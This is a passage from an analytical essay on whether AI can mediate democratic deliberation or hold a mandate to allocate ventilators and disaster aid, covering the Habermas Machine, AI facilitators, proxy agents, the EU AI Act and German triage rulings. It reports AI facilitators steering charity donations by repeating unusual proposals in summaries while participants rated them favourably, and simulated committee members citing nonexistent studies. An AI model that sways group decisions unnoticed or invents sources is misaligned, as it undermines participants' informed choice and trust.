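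Cases are harder when the rule is incomplete. The Covid-19 guidance, for example, does not define "a reasonable life expectancy". Software can apply the phrase if officials set a number, such as ten years. Otherwise, whoever applies it has to interpret it. A doctor who does so can give her reasons, hear the family's objections and take the blame if she was wrong. If a language model interprets the phrase instead and classes 12 years as too short, the 70-year-old loses the ventilator because of a value judgement that no person made.

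## Can AI take part in democratic deliberation?

Officials could ask the public to decide what "a reasonable life expectancy" means before an emergency, rather than leaving it to a doctor or a language model. The public could do this through democratic deliberation, in which people who will be bound by a decision exchange reasons in public, as equals who may change their minds. SAPEA argues that AI cannot take part in this. How far that is true depends on whether the AI is running the discussion, speaking for people who are absent, or arguing for a position of its own.

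### What deliberation requires

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion decided only by the better argument. In 1989 Joshua Cohen, an American political philosopher, described an ideal procedure for deliberation. Participants give reasons for and against proposals, have equal standing whatever their wealth or power, look for a result that all can accept, and treat that result as binding. If they can't agree, they vote. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, puts more weight on the quality of the decision. She thinks a large and varied group will notice things that a few experts miss, so she favours assemblies of ordinary citizens. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes such an assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to slow the development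 of AI.

All three expect people to change their minds when they hear a good argument. The kidney surveys only recorded what people already thought.

A language model can give reasons and revise an answer when someone objects, although it may give way to a bad objection as readily as to a good one. It does much worse on the other requirements, which are being bound by the result and having equal standing. A model will never need a ventilator or live in a flooded village, so the result does not bind it as it binds the residents. Equal standing makes little sense for software because anyone could run a thousand copies of a model, and if each copy had a vote, they could outvote the residents.

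But these requirements apply to the people who decide, not to an interpreter or a chairperson. The Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) distinguishes AI that supports human deliberation, AI that takes part alongside people, and AI that replaces them. A supporting tool may misrepresent people in its summaries, an AI participant may introduce harmful ideas, and a discussion among AI agents alone takes away people's part in shaping their society.

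### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on thousands of people in the UK, usually in groups of five. The participants never talk to one another. A round on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes:

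1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model, trained on statements that earlier groups had rated highly, writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. If one statement would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote, it wins. The method also has a way to break cycles, and near-identical statements cannot split the vote.
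5. The system repeats this to produce several statements, which the participants rank themselves. The same voting rule picks the group's winner.
6. Each person privately criticises the winner. The system writes revised statements in the same way, and people rank those and choose between the original winner and the revised one.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups the mediator and promised that person a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine is better than an experienced mediator.

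People preferred the statement revised after the critiques to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases, and a further experiment showed that this was not just because the revised statement came later. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20 and one that splits four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in every fifth group. It did not rise when people only read each other's opinions, but it did seem to rise when a human mediator wrote the better statement. The procedure may therefore explain the increase more than the use of AI does.

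The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the machine does not check facts. If a group wrongly believed that patients over 70 never survive on a ventilator, the machine could turn that belief into a well-written statement of common ground.

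### Does agreement settle anything?

Some critics object to the machine's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, because he did not think people should organise a discussion around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of target, training data and voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for.

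In triage, a statement such as "we should save as many people as possible while treating everyone fairly" could win nearly universal support without indicating who gets the ventilator. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay on the Habermas Machine, offers a partial answer to this problem. Common ground can include a clear account of a disagreement ("we agree on X but disagree about Y"), and the group can then vote or negotiate on Y.

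There is some evidence that the statements that best represent a group may be too abstract to use as rules. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of turning a set of opinions into one statement. Two AI judges rated each statement from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The statements that best represented the participants scored only 2.2 and 1.5. Telling a model to be specific raised the scores to 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated the specific statements as much less representative and the other as only slightly less, so it is unclear how much agreement a group must give up to get a usable rule.

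The main attraction of AI mediation is scale. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that equality, mass participation and thoughtful discussion are hard to combine. A referendum has equality and mass participation, while a small assembly has equality and thoughtful discussion. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests a way to include 1,000 residents. The AI would find common ground within each of 100 virtual tables of ten people, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the AI's statements of common ground at every stage.

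Such a system would need to protect minorities. If every stage simply followed its majority, just 216 people out of 1,000 could determine the result (six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters). The Habermas Machine has given minorities more weight than that, but only in tests with small groups. It also relies on predicting what each person would prefer, and according to the essay, models may make these predictions less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or another language. In a flood, official warnings may also have failed to reach these people.

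### When AI runs a live discussion

Later experiments let AI join live conversations. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Groups of three discussed three charities at a time for five minutes, and each person proposed a split before and after each discussion. This task is closer to a relief committee's work than a debate about the voting age is.

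The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because it was already high without them. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and often said that it made the discussion more inclusive. The transcripts do not support this, because people's shares of the conversation were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and each group sent slightly fewer messages.

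The facilitators also affected where the money went. One of them lowered the share for the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points compared with groups that had no facilitator. In a $10 million relief fund, that shift would move $550,000. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more established by repeating them in summaries of the discussion. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it should be repeated. But measuring user satisfaction would not reveal this problem, since people liked the facilitators that were influencing them.

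More limited help may carry less risk. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which a language model suggested politer or clearer ways to phrase messages in arguments between political opponents. The conversations improved, but people's views on the policy did not shift.

Many people may not want to take part in deliberation that uses AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of tasks such as summarising arguments, checking facts and choosing balanced participants. They randomly described each task as the work of a human or an AI system. People were less willing to join a discussion when AI did the task, and expected the discussion to be worse. The effect was weaker among people who saw more benefits in AI and stronger among those who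 saw more risks.

The charity experiment is consistent with this, because its participants had already agreed to take part and compared an AI facilitator with no facilitator rather than with a human one. Experience might make sceptics more comfortable with AI, but only if they attend. An assembly on triage that used AI could lose many of them, and then recommend a larger role for AI than the public would accept. Organisers could reduce this risk by offering a human facilitator as an alternative.

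### Speaking for people who are absent

The people with the most at stake in an emergency are often the hardest to consult. They may be unconscious, looking after children or cut off by floodwater. An AI system that could predict what they would have said would be very useful.

Low and colleagues tried something like this on Habermolt, a public website. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent can then join discussions while the user is away, write an opinion on the user's behalf, and rank possible group statements. When the researchers wrote their report, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

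Agents that relied on their notes tended to write similar opinions. On a measure of textual similarity where 1 is the maximum, opinions in the same discussion averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, and users who complete an interview may differ from the rest, but the pattern suggests that the agents filled gaps in their notes with what the underlying model would normally write.

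Low and colleagues did not test whether this affects minorities more, but there is reason to expect that it does. Suppose that 70% of people in every part of a region want to save the most lives and 30% want to put remote villages first. An agent that knows little about its user is most likely to be right if it guesses the majority view. If every agent does this, each has a 70% chance of being right, but together they report that everyone wants to save the most lives, even though no agent is biased against the minority. Dickerson and colleagues found a similar narrowing in the kidney dilemmas, where models chose the less popular patient far less often than people did.

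Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site ever revised one. Someone on a ventilator could not do so. Low and colleagues point out that deliberation is supposed to change people's preferences. The user is not there to hear the arguments, so even a perfectly accurate agent can at most report what the user thought beforehand. This may be better than ignoring absent people, but a relief committee should treat the agent's report as a forecast with a margin of error, not as a vote.

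### A voice of its own?

The best case for letting AI argue its own position comes from Landemore's concern with the quality of decisions. If a group benefits from considerations that its members would miss, the source of those considerations should not matter much. Zhu and Lazar found that language models discussing written dilemmas raised thousands of points that philosophers had left out. A model also has no relatives among the patients and faces no social penalty for raising an unpopular point.

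However, a human participant who proposes withdrawing ventilators from the sickest patients must accept that the rule may one day apply to them or their family, while a model faces no such risk. If every forum used the same model, they would also all hear the same perspective, which would reduce the variety that Landemore values. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the relationships between people that define democratic participation. Neighbours who have argued face to face may find it easier to accept a decision that goes against them.

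SAPEA is right that AI cannot be a party to democratic deliberation, because it has no equal standing and the result does not bind it. But it can still inform the people who deliberate, as expert witnesses already do in citizens' assemblies, where they contribute knowledge but have no vote. AI could fill that role if the assembly could check its output and call other witnesses.

AI systems can also argue among themselves for people to watch. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, in which six language-model characters act as an ethics committee. Each follows a written description of a moral outlook or a job. They make opening statements, reply to one another and vote in secret, and the system records everything. The test case was a ventilator shortage with four possible policies:

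- **Reassessment:** give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, check every 48 hours, and withdraw them from patients whose outlook has collapsed.
- **Lottery for ties:** rank patients by prognosis, and settle ties by a lottery that slightly favours deprived areas and health service staff.
- **No withdrawal:** allocate once by prognosis, and let patients keep the ventilator unless treatment becomes futile.
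- **Essential workers:** reassess as in the first policy, but give essential workers extra points.

The designer ran two panels with four characters in common and two seats changed.

| Character | Vote in the first panel | Vote in the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassessment | Lottery for ties |
| Consequentialist | Reassessment | Lottery for ties |
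| Virtue ethicist | Lottery for ties | No withdrawal |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery for ties | Not present |
| Care ethicist | Lottery for ties | Not present |
| Legal adviser | Not present | Lottery for ties |
| Kantian | Not present | No withdrawal |

Both panels voted four to two to settle ties by lottery, but three of the four returning characters changed their votes. The legal adviser had warned that withdrawing ventilators might break the law, and the consequentialist now counted lawsuits and the loss of public trust among the harms. The designer concludes that changing the members changed the reasoning of the whole group. That is plausible, but language models' answers also vary from run to run, and two debates are too few to separate the effects.

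The characters sometimes cited studies that do not exist, and a disability-rights advocate written by a researcher may leave out what a disabled person would have said. The record of a simulated debate is therefore more useful as a list of arguments to check than as evidence of what a real committee would decide. A hospital board could read it, ask a lawyer about the legal risk, and invite the groups whose views the characters imitated.

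### Deliberating before the emergency

Doctors usually have to allocate ventilators within hours, and occasionally within minutes, as *What if some patients are more “important” than others?* points out. Until recently, nobody could have gathered a large committee and reached a majority view in that time. Video calls and AI mediators have made this more feasible, since a round with the Habermas Machine takes only 15 minutes. But patients and their families would be in no condition to take part as equals. Participants would also know which patient each rule favoured, whereas people who discuss a rule years ahead do not know who will need the ventilator.

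Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and their partners organised such discussions in Maryland well before Covid-19. They began with pilots in an affluent suburb and an inner-city neighbourhood. *The Community Speaks* (Daugherty Biddison, 2014) reports that participants' views depended largely on their experience of where they lived. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) describes the 15 half-day forums that the team had held across the state by May 2014, with 324 people. Eight were for the general public and seven for health and disaster workers. The organisers kept the two groups apart so that laypeople would not defer to the workers.

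Participants read about an imagined influenza pandemic and six principles for allocating ventilators. They discussed the principles in groups of five to nine with a trained facilitator, then put questions to a panel of specialists, who were told to give facts without bringing in their own values. The table gives participants' answers to the surveys they took at the end of the process.

| Principle | Should count often or always, all participants | First principle to use, public | First principle to use, health and disaster workers |
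|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to survive the illness | 71.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% |
| Likely to live longest afterwards | 56.3% | 29.3% | 54.9% |
| Value to others in a pandemic | 48.1% | 19.3% | 12.7% |
| Fewest life stages lived | 29.5% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| First come, first served | 21.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Lottery | 4.2% | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Like the specialists in medical ethics, most participants wanted to combine principles, but the public was much less inclined than the professionals to start from length of life. Black participants' odds of wanting length of life to count often or always were about a third of white participants' odds, while their odds of wanting first come, first served to count that often were more than twice as high. Specialists reject queues because queues favour the well connected. Some laypeople had a similar worry about every rule, expecting patients without insurance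 to lose out whichever one was official.

The forums also asked whether doctors should ever move a ventilator from one patient to another when both would die without it. After the discussion, 63% said yes, 22% said no and 15% were unsure. Among people who answered both before and after, half had changed their minds. Some might have changed their answers without the discussion, as participants did in the repeated kidney surveys, and there was no comparison group to check this against. Even so, an AI agent that represented these people using their earlier answers would have misstated the later views of half of them.

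The participants were volunteers who advised the state but decided nothing, so the forums fell short of Cohen's ideal. *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation* (Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues, 2020) lists three objections critics raise to giving the public such a role: elected representatives already speak for the public, emotive topics may cause confusion, and people will be frustrated if they can't see how their views affected the policy. The last is the most serious for the Maryland forums, where views on withdrawal diverged and any single rule would disappoint many people. The team repeated the forums with 30 people in Central Texas, where participants put much more emphasis on obligations to family. A rule that one state has discussed thoroughly may therefore not suit another.

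### What a forum cannot foresee

No forum can anticipate every case. During Covid-19, disabled people who used their own ventilators at home feared that a hospital might give those ventilators to other patients. *Against Personal Ventilator Reallocation* (Reynolds, Guidry-Grimes and Savin, 2020) argues that this would be an assault on a person's body and should never happen. The Maryland question about moving ventilators did not distinguish a patient's own machine from the hospital's, so a "yes" does not show that participants would have accepted taking a patient's own.

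Participants can also endorse a principle without being able to see how a tool will apply it. One participant found it "much easier to work with hard numbers than make value judgments". *Too Many Patients…A Framework to Guide Statewide Allocation of Scarce Mechanical Ventilation* (Biddison, Faden and colleagues, 2018) sets out the framework that followed, which uses a basic scoring system with some modifications. But Miller and colleagues found that the SOFA score ranked some Black patients too low under a Maryland triage plan, a problem nobody could have discovered by discussing whether survival matters.

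Forums therefore need to meet again when new evidence or problems appear, and to do so faster than in the past. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, American consultations on kidney transplants produced an algorithm that weighs ten variables and that doctors and patients praised, but the process took 20 years.

AI could help people prepare for deliberation. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some first talked to a chatbot that helped them think through their own views without steering them. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those of people who had not reflected beforehand, and 0.27 higher than those of people who had reflected alone. The gain is modest: if the scores follow a bell curve, a discussion after the chatbot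 would score higher than one without reflection about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The gain was largest in groups whose members disagreed, as people in forums on triage usually do.

Simulated debates could help organisers find questions they have missed. *KITA AI* (Curto, 2026) presents a system in which language-model agents play the people a policy would affect. The system gives officials each side's reasons and treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. Someone planning a forum on ventilators might notice from a simulated debate that nobody had mentioned people who bring their own ventilators, and invite some of them.

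Software could also show participants what their preferences imply together. Suppose a hospital has 100 ventilators and patients need one for ten days on average, so about ten become free each day. If 30 new patients a day need one and doctors may never withdraw a ventilator, the hospital can apply its chosen principle only to the ten free machines. The other 90 stay with whoever came earlier, even if someone with far better prospects arrives today. Biddison and colleagues also point out that without withdrawal, any system drifts towards first come, first served. Many participants disliked both withdrawal and first come, first served. If they could change the number of patients or the withdrawal rule in a model, they would see, before anyone's life depended on it, that in a severe shortage they would have to accept one of the two.

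## Who could give AI a mandate to allocate in an emergency?

The people at Maryland's forums could recommend a rule for allocating ventilators, but only the state could adopt one. In its fourth objection, SAPEA doubts that AI has a mandate to exercise this kind of power. A mandate must come from a process that the people affected have reason to accept.

### Why being right does not put anyone in charge

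Suppose two hospitals use identical software to rank patients for ventilators. At the first, the state published the ranking rule, heard objections and ordered hospitals to apply it. At the second, the supplier switched the software on during a surge without telling anyone. The rankings would be the same, but only patients refused a ventilator at the second hospital could rightly complain that a company had decided the matter with no right to do so.

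The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the idea that knowing best gives someone authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he answers the would-be expert ruler with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund accepts that some people judge political questions better than others, but he argues that expertise alone gives nobody a right to rule, because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. By the same reasoning, an excellent record alone does not give a triage model the right to allocate.

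John Danaher applied this reasoning to machines in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), using "algocracy" to mean government by algorithm. He argued that public decisions are legitimate partly because people can take part in them and understand them. In his view, algorithms too complex to follow threaten that legitimacy even when they improve the results, and he doubted that human reviewers could fully restore it. Danaher later proposed giving machines some tragic choices. This fits his earlier argument if people first decide openly to hand those choices over, as he asks. His suggestion that designers could hide how a system balances the values is harder to reconcile with it.

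Seth Lazar, a philosopher who writes about algorithmic power, separates what power is used for, how it is used and who uses it. The supplier's software may serve a good purpose and still fail on the other two. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar argues that those who govern by algorithm owe an explanation to the whole community, because citizens need it to judge whether the right people are using power in the right way. Writing to a family to explain how the software scored their father would not be enough, because the public would also need to know who chose the score and on what authority.

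### Officials, rules or results

The strictest view is that only accountable office-holders may make allocation decisions. The legal theorists Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argued in *The Case Against Privatization* (2013) that some acts, such as punishing a criminal, count as the community's own only when public officials carry them out. Officials, unlike contractors, work within a practice that requires them to defer to the public's view of the common interest. Dorfman and Harel were writing about private companies, but software is even further removed from that practice than a contractor is.

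This view makes it clear whom to hold responsible, but it is hard to apply when callers far outnumber dispatchers. Officials also rarely decide unaided. A dispatcher who follows a protocol is using a judgement that someone else made years earlier.

On a second view, a tool may carry out a rule if people made the rule democratically and can contest it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, applies a version of this view to American government agencies and distinguishes three kinds of decision. In high-volume cases, such as benefit claims, officials match facts to fairly definite criteria, and AI could help a great deal. In technical rulemaking, such as setting air quality standards, AI could make the evidence easier to follow without replacing expert judgement. The third kind is trade-offs on which reasonable people disagree even when the science is clear. Caputo holds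 that these need democratic legitimation, which no technical system can supply, however capable, and that AI should show what is being decided and who would win or lose, but leave the decision to people.

Ventilator allocation, which is not one of Caputo's examples, involves all three. Whether to count lives or years of life is a value-laden trade-off. Choosing a score that predicts survival equally well for Black and White patients is a technical question. Once a state has settled both, comparing two patients mostly means applying the rule. A state could therefore give software a mandate to compare patients without giving it one to decide between counting lives and counting years of life.

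The danger is that a trade-off gets settled in a step that looks technical. Caputo calls this value laundering and would require agencies to record how they chose any setting that involves values, including which error rates they will tolerate. A hospital's alarm threshold of 1% or 10% would be such a setting. Caputo also proposes a test for when updating a model amounts to amending the rule it applies, which would require the agency to repeat a public process. Replacing a model that prioritises the young with one that prioritises light drinkers would presumably count as an amendment.

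This view is harder to apply in emergencies because contesting a rule takes time. Caputo describes a recent American revision of the limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years and 700,000 public comments to change one number. Mistakes can also be harder to remedy. If a flawed system has handled a mass of benefit claims, a court can send the matter back to the agency, which can pay people what it owes them, but no court can reverse a ventilator decision once the patient has died. People would therefore have to do most of the contesting before the emergency, with a very quick appeal at the bedside for errors of fact.

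A third view is that good enough results can justify delegation. Its best-known basis is Joseph Raz's theory of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz held that one party normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying the first than by using their own judgement. The theory seems to allow for AI, though Raz was not writing about it. A system would meet his condition if doctors would come closer to treating patients as they ought to by following its ranking than by relying on their own judgement. Raz added that meeting this condition is not enough where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly.

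The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that a good reason to follow someone's advice does not give that person a right to be obeyed. An investor may do best by following a brilliant financial adviser, but wrongs nobody by ignoring the advice. Likewise, a hospital may have no duty to obey a brilliant model, although it might wrong its patients if ignoring the model means treating them worse than it could have.

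Judging results also requires a standard. Suppose 50 ventilators are available. Doctors save 30 patients, who live another 20 years on average, and a machine saves 33 patients, who live another 15. The machine saves three more lives, but the doctors save 105 more years of life (600 against 495). The machine's results justify delegation only if lives matter enough compared with years, and a mandate was needed to settle that question in the first place. The argument from results is much stronger when a system does better on every standard that people seriously defend. It also has force when the alternative is a queue that nobody chose.

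### When a forecast releases the money

Aid agencies already apply something close to the second view in forecast-based financing, which releases money once a forecast crosses an agreed threshold. One advantage is less political interference. A minister may delay declaring a drought because it looks like admitting failure, or may help friendly districts first. An agreed trigger avoids both problems, and outsiders can check whether it was applied as agreed.

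But whoever chooses the data, the model and the threshold gains the power to decide. By the formula for setting an alarm, a trigger at a 25% chance of drought implies that a missed drought is three times as bad as an unneeded payout, and a trigger at 50% implies that they are equally bad. Farmers who would go hungry might consider a missed drought far more than three times as bad, but they are seldom present when the contract is drafted.

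A wrong assumption in an insurer's model delayed a drought payout to Malawi. The country had bought insurance for the 2015–16 season from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union. The rains failed and more than six million people came to need food aid, but the model estimated that about 21,000 were affected, too few for a payout. It assumed that farmers grew a slower-maturing maize than most of them had planted. After a review, the insurer corrected the assumption and paid about $8 million, months after the government had declared a disaster.

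The World Bank's pandemic insurance, launched in 2017, paid out for Ebola only if the disease killed many people in one country and at least 20 in a second. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people but stayed almost entirely within the country, so the insurance paid nothing. Unlike the Malawian model, which had a fact wrong, the Ebola trigger worked as written, so any objection had to be to the choice of which outbreaks deserved money.

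Neither trigger used machine learning, which would have made the error in Malawi harder to find. The rules for a trigger could also let officials release money when it fails to fire, but not block money when it fires. This would have helped Malawi without letting a minister withhold aid, though officials could still favour the districts they liked by declaring exceptions for them.

### Does advice need a mandate too?

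SAPEA doubts whether AI has a mandate even to "support" such decisions. Taken literally, this doubt would also count against flood forecasts and the SOFA score, which a doctor can add up on paper. Without them, doctors and coordinators would decide with less information.

A score doesn't need its own authority if someone with authority has adopted it knowing what it measures and where it fails. The states that put SOFA in their triage plans had that authority, but they had not checked whether SOFA ranked Black patients correctly, which was a fault in how they used their mandate. The same test applies to a machine-learning model.

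A narrower version of the doubt is sound, because a tool can settle a value choice while appearing only to inform. Suppose staff have 40 seconds to decide, and a screen shows each patient's chance of survival but not how many years they might live. Whoever designed the screen has largely decided that staff will consider lives saved rather than life-years. A tool that recommends a single patient settles more of the choice, because it also combines the values with the facts. The more of the value choice a tool settles, the more its users need someone with authority to have approved that part of the choice.

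European data protection law already treats some decision support as a decision. People have a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them, with exceptions where, for example, a law authorises the processing and includes safeguards. In December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. Although the case was about credit, a triage score that staff almost always follow might count as a decision for the same reason.

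SAPEA also worries that staff may lose the skill of making moral judgements if they routinely pass hard choices to language models or rely on them when choosing. The officials would still have the mandate but would be less able to use it well. That is a reason to limit how staff use such tools, even if a parliament has approved every one of them.

### What the EU's AI Act permits

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for those it classes as high-risk. Its high-risk list (Annex III, point 5(d)) includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch first responders or set priorities for dispatching them, or triage emergency patients. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, published by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), says the Act will not ban these systems. Suppliers will have to manage risks, use suitable data,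 keep records and provide for human oversight.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of where the line falls.

| What the system does | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Sorts emergency calls by urgency and routes responders | High-risk |
| Listens to a call and helps the call-taker spot a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
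| Prioritises patients in an emergency department without clinical assessment | High-risk |
| Predicts how a wildfire will spread and clearly recommends where to send staff | High-risk |
| Interprets flood or fire risks in advance, for analysts and a commander to evaluate and confirm | Covered by 5(d), but exempt as preparatory |
| Shows a commander where casualties are and their body temperature | Covered by 5(d), but exempt as factual |
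| Transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | Outside 5(d) |
| Forecasts disasters with no link to dispatching | Outside 5(d) |

The system in the second row closely matches Corti, the call-listening system that van Wynsberghe and Robbins gave as an example of AI with no moral role. The draft still classes it as high-risk, because the classification depends on what a system is for and what could go wrong. The wildfire system is also high-risk, although the Commission describes it as supporting staff without replacing their decisions. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) that adding a clinician's review does not take a system out of the high-risk class, since human oversight is one of the duties that apply to that class. European lawmakers therefore share SAPEA's concern about decision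 support but respond with safeguards, while SAPEA questions the mandate itself.

The boundary between a "clear recommendation" and preparatory intelligence will be hard to enforce. A tired commander may follow a map that shades one valley dark red as readily as a written instruction. A forecast that triggers the release of aid money may fall outside point 5(d), because money is not a first response service. A model that selected individuals for public aid, as Togo's did, would probably be high-risk in the EU under point 5(a), which covers eligibility for essential public assistance.

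None of this gives anyone a mandate. The Commission notes in its guidance on policing that classing a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU or national law. A supplier could meet every requirement even if no one had authorised the hospital to prioritise saving lives over saving life-years. The Act does help people contest decisions. For most Annex III systems, Article 86 gives anyone significantly affected by a decision based on the system a right to an explanation of its role in that decision. Lazar asks for more than an explanation to the individual.

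SAPEA overstates what the Act prohibits. It says Article 14 "explicitly prohibits" human-out-of-the-loop systems for high-risk uses, and that this rules out fully autonomous decisions even when time is critical. The article's wording, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people "can effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's "level of autonomy", a phrase that would make little sense if the article banned autonomy. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page based on the law as amended in July 2026, also summarises the article as a duty to design systems that allow human oversight.

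The fifth paragraph of Article 14, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, forbids anyone to act on an identification by certain biometric systems until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Lawmakers could therefore have required human approval before action for ambulances or triage, but they did not. A dispatch system that sends the nearest ambulance at once, while a supervisor watches and can stop it, could comply with Article 14. A system that nobody could effectively oversee could not comply, so SAPEA is right about that extreme case. The data protection rule on solely automated decisions better supports SAPEA's broader claim, but that rule has exceptions. Inspectors also have to decide what counts as effective oversight, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*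 (2025) describes ways to test it, from simple checklists to costly experiments.

The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SAPEA warns that this could cover tools used to respond to a terrorist attack or a chemical or nuclear incident if a government handles it as a security matter, though ordinary civil protection stays within the Act. Because the exemption requires exclusive use, a hospital's everyday triage software would still be subject to the Act even if some of its patients had been injured in a bombing. A tool that an army kept for such attacks might be exempt, and the people it ranked would then have fewer protections.

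The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, partly because the bodies drafting the technical standards missed their deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Parliament voted 423 to 57 in June 2026 for the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates its entry into force to 27 July.

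Systems listed in Annex III, including those for dispatch and triage, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Triage software that is also a medical device may fall into both categories. Osborne Clarke reads the draft guidelines as applying both sets of rules together, but the draft also describes the Annex III route as being for cases where the product route does not apply, so it is unclear which date would apply.

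According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, systems already on the market when the rules start need not comply unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. An emergency call centre that buys a tool in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before the rules apply to it.

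### Germany's legislature loses its rule

A mandate might come from a parliament, but two rulings by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court show that parliaments' authority over triage is also open to challenge. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Germany had no law on who should get intensive care in a shortage. Professional societies' recommendations to doctors listed frailty and other serious illnesses as signs of poorer prospects. Nine people with disabilities or serious illnesses complained that this could lead doctors to pass them over.

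In December 2021 the court decided that the legislature had breached the constitution by doing nothing to protect disabled people from discrimination in triage. It accepted that doctors may consider how likely a patient is to survive the current illness. The legislature could set either criteria or procedures, such as requiring more than one doctor to decide, but it could not leave the matter entirely to the medical profession.

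The federal parliament responded in 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The law required doctors to allocate scarce intensive care by patients' current and short-term chances of survival alone, without regard to age, disability or long-term life expectancy. Two experienced specialists had to agree, and doctors could not withdraw treatment from one patient to give it to another. In the example where treatment would bring a 30-year-old's chance of survival to 90% and a 70-year-old's to 70%, the younger patient would presumably have got the ventilator.

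Emergency and intensive care doctors then brought their own complaints, objecting that the law interfered with their professional judgement, including by forbidding withdrawal. In a decision published in November 2025, the court struck the rules down. It held that the constitution's protection of occupational freedom covers doctors' decisions about whether and how to treat, so only a legislature with the power to do so may restrict them. The federal parliament may legislate against infectious diseases, but the court found that these rules dealt with the consequences of a pandemic rather than fighting the disease, so the power to make them belonged to Germany's states.

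Software that applied section 5c faithfully would have had a parliament's authority in 2023 and lost it in 2025, even if its code and accuracy had not changed. Under the second ruling, a law that binds doctors' treatment decisions restricts their occupational freedom. An official order to follow a machine's ranking would presumably do so too, and would need a proper legal basis. The court did not find the 2022 criteria unjust, so a state could perhaps enact similar ones. But the sixteen states could also enact different rules, and a patient's chances might then depend on which state they were treated in.

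### Disability law and American triage plans

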